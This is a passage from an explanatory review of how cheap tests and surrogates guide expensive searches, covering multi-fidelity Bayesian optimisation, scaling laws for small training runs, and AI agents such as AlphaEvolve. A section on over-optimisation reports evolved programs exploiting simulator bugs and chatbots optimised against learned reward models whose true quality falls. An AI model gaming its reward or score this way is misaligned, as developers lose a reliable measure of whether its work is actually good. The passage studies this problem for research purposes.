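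Li and colleagues' method, Hyperband, reduces this risk by running successive halving several times with fresh candidates and different amounts of early training. In their example, the first run starts with 81 candidates at one unit each, and the others start with 27 at three units, nine at nine, six at 27 and five at 81. A slow learner like the one above has a good chance in the last three runs. The five runs use 1,701 units in total, still about a quarter of 6,561.

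In a test on a network that reads handwritten digits, the run that started with 27 candidates did best, and Hyperband did nearly as well without anyone having to know beforehand which run to choose. On three harder sets of images, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than fully training randomly chosen candidates. But on two of them, repeating only the run with the least early training did better still. Early scores were evidently reliable there, so Hyperband wasted some effort on the other runs.

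At worst, Hyperband is slower than random search by a limited factor, according to *DEHB* (2021), a paper on a later method. However, it chooses candidates at random rather than using earlier results, so other methods can overtake it in a long search.

### Predicting the expensive result

A team can learn more from its cheap tests if it also learns how they differ from the expensive ones. In 2000 Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a statistical model for this, which *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026) applies to simulations of the Earth's climate and environment. For a candidate x,

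expensive result(x) = ρ × cheap result(x) + δ(x)

The scaling factor ρ is the same for every candidate, while the correction δ varies. Suppose drag in a wind tunnel is usually about 1.1 times the drag in a simulation, plus 10 units for shapes with blunt noses. If the simulation gives 200 for a new blunt shape, the predicted wind-tunnel drag is 1.1 × 200 + 10, or 230. The thrust and power of Durand and Lesley's propellers were 6 to 10% higher at full size than in the models, so a scaling factor of about 1.08 would have removed most of the error.

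The model treats both the cheap result and the correction as Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that fits a curve through known results, assuming that similar candidates perform similarly. It also gives a margin of error, which widens for candidates unlike any already tested. The method saves money when the correction is simpler than the performance, because a few expensive tests are then enough to estimate the correction.

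The same formula can link several tests in a chain, from the cheapest to the most expensive. This requires ranking the tests by fidelity, which is not always possible. *A graphical multi-fidelity Gaussian process model* (2021) gives the example of five simulators of colliding atomic nuclei, which cannot be put in a single order because they simplify the physics in different ways.

Bayesian optimisation uses such a model to choose the next candidate. One common rule picks the candidate with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. A candidate expected to beat the current best by 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has an expected improvement of 0.20. Another expected to fall one point short, with a standard deviation of 2, has an expected improvement of 0.40. The rule picks the second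 because it has a reasonable chance of being much better.

With several levels of test, the rule also has to choose the level. Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, describe a version that multiplies three numbers:

value of a test = expected improvement × correlation with the expensive result × (cost of the expensive test / cost of this test)

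For the second candidate above, the expensive test has a value of 0.40 × 1 × 1, or 0.40. A cheap test with a correlation of 0.9 and a fifteenth of the cost has a value of 0.40 × 0.9 × 15, or 5.4, so the cheap test comes first. If the cheap test has no noise, repeating it would reveal nothing new, so its value drops to zero after the first run. That leaves only the expensive test for that candidate, and its value is then compared with the values of cheap tests of other candidates.

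Sabanza-Gil and colleagues tried the approach on 608 porous crystals called covalent organic frameworks, looking for the one that best separates xenon from krypton. The expensive test was a detailed simulation that took 230 minutes, and the cheap one was a simpler calculation that took 15. Their results agreed very closely, with a squared correlation (R²) of 0.98. A search using both tests reached the researchers' target, 90% of the improvement achieved with expensive tests alone, for up to 68% less money. On two other chemical problems the savings were up to 59% and 56%. The researchers chose all three problems because each had a good cheap test, so these savings are probably larger than usual.

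### When cheap tests make the search worse

In one of those problems, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues made the cheap test worse by raising its cost from a sixth of the expensive test's to half and lowering its R² to 0.49, a correlation of 0.7. One rule for choosing tests then saved only 7%, and the other failed to reach the target. They suggest using a cheap test only if it costs less than about a tenth as much as the expensive one and has an R² above 0.8. This rule of thumb comes from only a few problems, and the two-stage funnel shows that a much weaker test can be worthwhile if it is cheap enough. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review, similarly says that cheap tests are useful when they provide enough information for their cost.

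The choice of statistical model matters too. Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, compared 15 models on nine problems. The standard model of Kennedy and O'Hagan's type came first on two smooth mathematical functions but near the bottom on four problems with molecules and materials. One of these was the search through the same 608 crystals, where Sabanza-Gil and colleagues had succeeded with a related model. The best crystal the standard model found fell short of the true best by 6.55 on average, compared with 0.41 for the best neural network. Lee and colleagues think the standard model fails because it assumes that performance changes equally smoothly everywhere, which is often untrue of molecules.

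They also separately varied the cheap test's overall R² and how many of its ten best candidates were among the true ten best. The neural networks' advantage over the standard model grew as agreement on the top ten fell, but hardly changed with R². A cheap test that easily separates bad candidates from average ones may have a high overall correlation and still be poor at ranking the best.

The worst case is a search that never uses the real test. Chemists often run a whole search in simulation and take only the few best molecules to the laboratory. In *Out-Of-The-Loop Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Sutter, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that such a search can settle on the wrong candidate, and that even an unlimited number of cheap tests cannot correct it. This happens when part of the real result appears in none of the cheap tests and that part changes which candidate is best. For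 example, a simulation might score two molecules 9 and 8 but leave out an effect that lowers the first by 3 and raises the second by 1, so their real scores are 6 and 9. Testing several finalists in the laboratory would help only if the better molecule is among them. Sutter and colleagues reduce the resulting loss by adding laboratory results from earlier, related projects.

### Why the winner's score is too high

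Suppose a surrogate's score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, both following normal curves and averaging zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a candidate's expected quality is then

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

At a fidelity of 0.5, the error has three times the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the quality, so a winner is only a quarter as good as its score. As before, choosing from 100 candidates gains 1.25 and choosing from 10,000 gains 1.93, but the winners score about 5.0 and 7.7. Their scores are inflated because the search selects for lucky errors as well as for quality, and the gap between score and quality widens from about 3.8 with 100 candidates to 5.8 with 10,000.

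In this simple case, a harder search never makes the true result worse. It can make the result worse when the surrogate is less accurate for extreme candidates than for ordinary ones, as with the Formula One floors that looked best in simulation but bounced on the track. Engineers call the general problem over-optimisation.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many examples from programs that improve designs by imitating natural selection. When Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures in the 1990s, his program calculated movement in steps, and its errors built up when body parts moved quickly, so some of the winners swam impossibly fast by twitching small parts of their bodies. In a later project on soft robots, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Selection produced tiny robots that sank into the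 ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them back out, which made them vibrate along the floor.

Robert Feldt got a similar result in 1997 with a program that designed systems for stopping aircraft on a carrier. It found designs with nearly perfect scores almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the recorded value sometimes became zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing.

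Researchers can fix errors like these but may then find others. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The first search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists ruled that out, the next search broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues chose such stories because they were surprising, so the collection does not show how often searches go wrong this way.

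### Learned reward models

AI companies face the same problem when they train chatbots. Asking people to judge every answer is expensive, so developers have people choose between pairs of answers and train a neural network, called a reward model, on those choices. They then use the reward model to score new answers. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when a search relies too heavily on such a model. To avoid paying for human judgments, they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They generated up to 60,000 answers to a question, picked the one that a small model scored highest, and scored that answer with the large model.

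The large model's score first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are fitted constants, and d measures how far the chosen answers differ from the chatbot's usual ones. For the best of n answers, d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true score peaks when d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the results would be as follows.

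| Answers generated | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a slightly worse result than choosing from 100. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data improved the true score. But their "true" score came from another model, so they could not measure how far either model differed from what people want.

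*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Developers therefore can't avoid the problem just by leaving out the reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how hard to search with a given amount of data. In their model, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

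√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the search effort, equal to d². Once K exceeds ln M, searching harder adds nothing and may do harm. For best-of-n selection, this means that the number of answers worth generating grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

They tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted the best true scores very well. If the gain were proportional to √(ln M), the 500-fold increase in data across that range would raise it by only 40%. A formula using ln M without the square root fitted some of their results almost as well, so the exact shape is still uncertain.

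### Reducing over-optimisation

The most reliable remedy is to keep money for real tests. A new real test of the top design gives an unbiased estimate of its quality, and testing several leading designs can also change which one is chosen. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) measures success only by real performance, so cheap tests have value only if they lead to better candidates for the expensive test.

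Designers can also use the new results to update the surrogate. They search for a while, run the real test on some of the unusual candidates they find, retrain the surrogate on the results, and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot itself changes in response to its scores. Dividing the same total change into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final true score by β × d × ln k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. They calculated this rather than testing it, and they assumed that each new reward model is as good as the first. The extra rounds would not remove the ordinary inflation from selecting lucky errors.

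A third remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. If one candidate has a predicted score of 10 with a margin of 4, and another has 9 with a margin of 1, subtracting the margins gives 6 and 8, so the second wins. This suits a final choice, which no later test will check. Bayesian optimisation instead favours uncertain candidates, because a real test can still reveal a bad choice during a search. Even then, this can backfire if the margins are inaccurate. When Lee and colleagues used one neural network's uncertainty to guide its search for crystals, its average shortfall rose from 0.88 to 6.13.

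Researchers often estimate uncertainty by training several surrogates and measuring how much they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which penalising this disagreement, or using a similar penalty, helped. One of these, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), found that it reduces the problem without eliminating it. Surrogates trained on the same data can share the same error and so agree on a bad candidate. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a chatbot for moving too far from its usual answers did not help much, as it had about the same effect on the true score as stopping the training earlier.

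## Small training runs as tests for large AI models

Chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Developers have many ideas for improving these models, such as new training data or a different network layout. But the final training run of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so no company can repeat it for every idea. Developers therefore try ideas on small models and estimate which would help a large one.

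A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A larger model also needs more training text. If model size and the amount of text grow in proportion, the compute needed (the number of arithmetic operations) grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. A run with 4 million parameters takes less than an hour on one chip. Even so, companies run so many experiments, many of them on much larger models, that the experiments together now cost more than the final run.

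### Predicting the loss of a large model

Developers usually score a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss of a model from its size and training data:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The other letters are constants that the developer fits to the results of small runs. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however large the model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If the developer always divides the compute C between size and data in the best way, the formula simplifies to

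loss = E + K / C^γ

where γ = αβ / (α + β). Suppose three small runs give the following losses.

| Compute, in units of the smallest run | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 2.80 |
| 10,000 | 2.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.20 (predicted) |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. If the drop keeps halving, the third will lower the loss by 0.2, and the loss will never go below 2.00. In the formula, E is 2, K is 1.6 and γ is about 0.15.

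Suppose that bad luck raised the middle result to 2.82. The same calculation would predict a loss of 2.17 for the large run and a floor of 1.91. On the original curve, reaching 2.17 would take about two and a half times the large run's compute. A tiny error in one small run has therefore caused a large error in the forecast. Lourie and colleagues found the same problem when they fitted several scaling laws to separate samples of real runs. The curves agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely, so a developer cannot choose a design just because its curve has the lowest floor.

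Extrapolation from small runs can still work very well. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction.

An earlier extrapolation misled developers for two years. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that as compute grew, model size should grow much faster than the amount of training text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. By that standard, many models of the time were trained on far too little text. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details that matter mostly in small models,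 such as whether to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

### Settings that carry over

Before training, developers also must choose settings called hyperparameters. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. In 2022, Yang and co-authors worked out how to adjust the learning rate for a network's width, the number of values that each layer passes to the next.

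Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* why wider models need lower learning rates. Each output of a layer is a sum over all the layer's inputs. With the usual training method, one step moves every parameter by about the same amount, and the resulting changes in the sum mostly push in the same direction. Doubling the width therefore doubles the change in the output, and halving the learning rate cancels this. If a learning rate of 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the best rate at 4,096 should be about 0.0006. Yang and co-authors tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took about 7% as much compute as training the large model.

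Many developers instead fit a formula that predicts the best settings from the size of the model and the amount of text. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) fitted one to models of up to about 500 million parameters and used it to choose settings for a model with 1.2 billion. The resulting loss was within 0.003 of the best they found in a full search at that size. Hyperparameters are therefore among the easiest things to test on small models, if the developer knows how each one should change with size.

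### Choosing training data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can also show which training data is best. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 collections of text that differed in their sources and filtering, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random starting points for each combination. They ranked the collections by how well the billion-parameter models did on ten multiple-choice tests, and checked how often the smaller models' results correctly predicted which of two collections would rank higher.

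Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores follow normal curves, this corresponds to a fidelity of about 0.81. Each small run used about 2% of the compute of a large one, so a developer could test all 25 collections with little more than half the compute of one large run. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the top collection this way gains about 1.6 standard deviations, compared with just under 2.0 from testing all 25 at full size.

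This is a very good trade, but the billion-parameter models are only about seven times the size of the 150-million-parameter ones, and frontier models are far larger. Magnusson and colleagues often saw one collection overtake another as the models grew, which a test at a single size cannot predict. A scaling law fitted to several sizes could in principle predict this, but none of the eight methods they tried made better choices than single-size tests for the same compute. Random variation was also a problem, because for some collections the standard deviation between repeated billion-parameter runs was as high as two percentage points on most tests. By Lehr's rule, confirming a one-point difference would then take about 64 runs with each collection.

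The choice of score made a large difference. Small models fail almost every programming problem, so counting correct solutions is a poor way to compare their training data. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability a model assigned to a correct answer, which can rise a thousandfold before the model produces that answer. On two programming tests, this raised the share of correct choices of training data from about the level of guessing to 80%. With similar scores, several well-known tests became more than 80% predictable from runs that used 0.01% of the compute. Measuring probability did not help on two mathematics tests.

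### The shrinking lead of new optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately, has been the standard one for years. Newer optimisers such as Muon adjust all the parameters in a layer's table of numbers together. Researchers have often claimed that new optimisers reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues compared ten of these optimisers with AdamW on models of four sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

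Much of the claimed advantage came from comparing a well-tuned new optimiser with a badly tuned old one. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser carefully, the best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. A scaling law they fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters.

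Results from unfinished runs were also misleading. Developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and during this stage the loss curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed several times, so successive halving could have dropped the eventual winner.

Small models are also harder to tune, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings and counted how many came close to the best loss. About 7.9% did at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. With four or even 16 settings per size, they found no clear scaling law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. If researchers try only a few settings for each design, the differences they measure may mostly reflect luck in tuning.

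Small training runs can settle design questions if they are tuned enough. Researchers took nearly three years to agree on where to put normalization layers, which keep the values inside a network at a manageable size. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with small runs that together used about as much compute as training five models with a billion parameters each. But they already knew the answer, and one way of extrapolating their curves predicted that the other design would do better at model sizes they had not tested.

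Qiu and colleagues think the advantage shrank because of poor settings, not the optimisers themselves. When they adjusted the learning rate and another setting correctly for model width, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage quickly disappeared. This plausibly explains Wen and colleagues' result, because the full search they used to check their formula at 1.2 billion parameters was for AdamW, so Muon may have been further from its best settings.

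Other comparisons give a mixed picture:

- *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined one refinement of Muon and found that about 90% of its apparent gain vanished after tuning the version without it. The small remainder grew with model size.
- *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in a type of network used to generate images and video, Muon kept its lead from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But each step took longer, so it did not save time in proportion.
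- *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon copes better than AdamW with large batches, the amounts of text a model processes before each adjustment. Large runs need large batches to keep many chips busy, so a small run with small batches can understate Muon's value.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), some developers of large models have chosen Muon, including the makers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. But training one large model with Muon does not show how AdamW would have performed.

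The model with the lower loss after initial training may not make the better chatbot. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. With enough initial training text, models trained with AdamW did better than those trained with Muon, and larger models needed less text per parameter to reach that point. A small test that measured only the loss from initial training would not have shown this.

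### Gains that grow with compute

The opposite error is to reject an idea because its benefit is small in a small model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, these improvements, including the change from the older LSTM network to the Transformer used today, cut compute only 7.9-fold. With published estimates for the improvements they did not test, the total was still below 100-fold.

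They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer, but to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. The gap widened because the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, which means its scaling law had a larger exponent γ.

Even a small difference in exponents has a large effect at large budgets. Suppose an old design has an exponent of 0.08 and a new one has 0.10, and the two do equally well at some small budget, so a test at that budget would show no difference. With 10,000 times that budget, the new design does as well as the old one would with 100,000 times, a tenfold gain. With 100 million times the original budget, the gain is hundredfold.

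Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute of 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. The change to Transformers contributes 352-fold, and the change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's contributes 3.7-fold. Together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The exact figures are doubtful because they are extrapolated far beyond the models tested, which had at most 29 million parameters. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, fitted formulas to published results instead of running experiments, and found that changes in exponents had contributed very little. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two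 large changes still accounted for most of the gain.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found ideas suited to large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, the pattern partly reflects what they looked for and does not prove that good ideas for small models are rare.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that some useful ideas might make small models worse. The Transformer, however, was clearly better than the LSTM even in their small models, so a small test would have picked the right design but greatly underestimated its value. Ideas that start level with the old design or slightly behind it are at greater risk of being missed, because developers would have little reason to try them at a larger size.

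### Abilities that small models lack

Users care about what a model can do, which is harder to predict than its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse, varied too much or showed no trend.

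A model's score on a task with many steps can jump suddenly even when the model improves steadily. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right half the time, it solves 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. A small model's score stays near zero while its success on each step improves, so a developer who sees only the final score cannot tell a helpful change from a useless one. The developer can sometimes tell them apart by scoring individual steps, or the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

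The details of the test also affect how predictable performance is. On a set of common-sense questions, performance followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments but rose and fell in another group's experiments, which offered fewer answer choices. Better forecasting methods may help. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of public models to predict accuracy later in training. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve.

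The difficulty also depends on what the developer changes. According to Lourie and colleagues (2026), models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss. A developer who changes only the network's layout can therefore usually rely on the loss, although the Muon results after fine-tuning suggest that this is not always safe when changing the optimiser.

Loss no longer reliably predicts task performance when the training data changes. In one comparison of two collections of training text, which one seemed better on a reading test depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on computer code. Magnusson and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring their models on the tasks directly. They also needed only to rank the collections, which is easier than predicting how well a large model will do.

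### Long reinforcement learning

After the initial training, developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had the model try each problem 16 times and compared each attempt with the group's average. If all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16, but one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance. A very small model may therefore be useless for testing reinforcement learning on hard problems.

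Khatri and colleagues used a model with eight billion parameters and shortened the training instead. They found that its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

success rate = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling that the method approaches. M is the compute needed to make half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. The table shows two hypothetical methods that both start at 20% and have B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain in 1,000 hours of one chip's time, while the second has a ceiling of 60% but takes 3,000 hours to make half its gain.

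| Chip-hours | Low ceiling, fast start | High ceiling, slow start |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 59% |

Khatri and colleagues found methods that looked better in short runs but worse in long ones. Some changes raised the model's performance ceiling. For example, calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision increased it from 52% to 61%. Other changes, such as which problems the model practised on and when, mostly affected how quickly it approached the ceiling. A short test can distinguish these two kinds of change only if it runs long enough to show the shape of the curve.

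In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and closely predicted the success rate at 100,000. That extrapolation was only twofold, far shorter than OpenAI's for GPT-4. They also had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours, which did not fit the curve well. Their main comparisons took 16,000 chip-hours each, or nearly two years on one chip, so a test of this kind takes thousands of times as much computing as training one of the tiny language models.

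Longer extrapolations have worked in computer games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted results for runs with up to 100 times as much compute in two games, Starpilot and Craftax. Elo ratings were much easier to predict than the average game score. In Craftax, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, so a developer using a few small runs to choose the size of a large model could have chosen badly. Training a language model to reason takes much more compute than training in these games, and it is not yet clear whether such long extrapolations would work for it.

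## AI agents that improve code and models through automatic tests

Since 2025 several groups have used AI agents, which are language models that can write and run programs over many steps without help, to propose candidates. An agent changes some code, an automatic test scores the result, and the agent uses the score to decide what to try next. Agents have made large improvements where such a test was quick and inexpensive to run, but have done much worse on research questions that only an expert can judge.

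### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by imitating natural selection. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes an earlier version from a database, along with a few other good ones as examples.
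2. It shows them to a language model, with their scores, and asks for changes.
3. It applies the changes to make a new candidate.
4. It tests the candidate and stores it in the database with its scores.

Each candidate program first gets a small, quick test that catches faulty programs, and goes on to harder tests only if it does well. The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the top scorer, so that the search does not get stuck on versions of one idea. A fast language model makes most of the proposals, and a slower, more capable one occasionally adds better ones. On a problem in matrix multiplication, the system did worse when it always started from the original program, and also when it used only a small language model.

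DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals, so each test could take at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and can use about 100 hours of computing to test each one. A million 20-minute tests take as much computing as 3,300 tests of 100 hours. A system that makes better proposals needs fewer tests, so each test can use more computing.

### Exact scores for Google's own code

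Google used AlphaEvolve on four parts of its computing systems. Two help train or run large language models such as Gemini, and one is a circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip.

| Task | How AlphaEvolve scored candidates | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Simulation of past workloads | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| Multiplying matrices when training Gemini | Running time on real chips | 23% faster on average |
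| Arithmetic circuit in the TPU | Area and power, with checks that it still worked | Removed unnecessary bits |
| Attention, the core calculation in a Transformer | Running time, with checks against the original's output | 32% faster |

A data centre wastes capacity when a machine runs out of memory but still has processor time to spare. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for avoiding this. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processor time and a share m of its free memory, the machine's priority is

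priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The rule gives a machine a score of −3 if the job would take half its processor time and half its memory, and −5.8 if the job would take half its processor time and a tenth of its memory. It therefore prefers machines where jobs use up both evenly. The simulator was a surrogate for the real system, but it replayed records of real workloads. Google checked the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then confirmed the gain after introducing the rule. Testing was also safe, because the rule only ranks machines that can already run the job.

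For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve's score measured the real outcome, which was speed. Chips multiply large matrices in blocks, and AlphaEvolve could change only the size of the blocks, which affects the speed but not the answer. It searched using half of the matrix sizes that Google had collected from users and was tested at the end on the other half. The search took days, compared with months for engineers. Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, which implies that these multiplications had taken about 5% of that time.

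Any replacement for the circuit or the attention code had to do the same thing as the existing version, so it could be checked against that version. Speeding up working code is therefore unusually easy to score. The circuit change probably mattered little, because Google's other design software found the same saving independently. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far moderate and say that months pass before they can help the next version of AlphaEvolve. That delay affects whether such gains can compound. They also exclude problems that need experiments by hand.

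Google DeepMind has since reported wider use of the system in a follow-up blog post, *AlphaEvolve* (2026). According to the post, the system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken months, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These claims come from Google or its customers. Outsiders cannot repeat measurements in Google's data centres, but they can check the mathematical results, such as a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar system with public code, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. So the method seems to work outside Google, though this does not confirm the savings in Google's data centres.

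### Five-minute training runs

In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the same idea to training a small language model. His program, autoresearch, has about 630 lines of code and runs on one chip, according to his announcement, which Garry's List quotes. A person writes instructions in plain English, and the agent edits the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this all night.

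Because the time is fixed, a change that slows down each training step is worthwhile only if the model learns enough extra per step to compensate. The time limit also favours changes that help early in training, as successive halving does.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training time. Fewer than 3% of the experiments succeeded, a lower rate than at any of the companies whose A/B tests Kohavi and colleagues examined. But if each run took five minutes, finding a successful change took only about three hours on one chip, on average.

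Karpathy then made the same 20 changes to a larger but still fairly small model, and it trained 11% faster. If the changes contributed equally, each added about half a per cent to the speed. One short run can easily be wrong by that much, so some of the 20 may have seemed to help only by chance. The test on the larger model showed that the changes helped as a group, but not which ones helped.

Anthropic sets a similar task for every new version of its model Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude Opus 4 had made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times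 as fast.

Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code is and do not represent speed-ups of real training. The improvement from 3 to 52 on the same code is more informative than the 52 alone. The human figure is for less than a day's work, and a person might get much further in a week. Anthropic ran the test internally, so the only evidence for the results is the company's own account.

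### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. One of its problems is that people may eventually have to train models more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this, in which a weak model labels the training examples and a stronger model has to learn from those imperfect labels. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving this problem to nine Claude agents. They scored each method by

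gap recovered = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

For example, suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% using the weak model's labels recovers 0.75 of the gap.

The strong model had four billion parameters and the weak one half a billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

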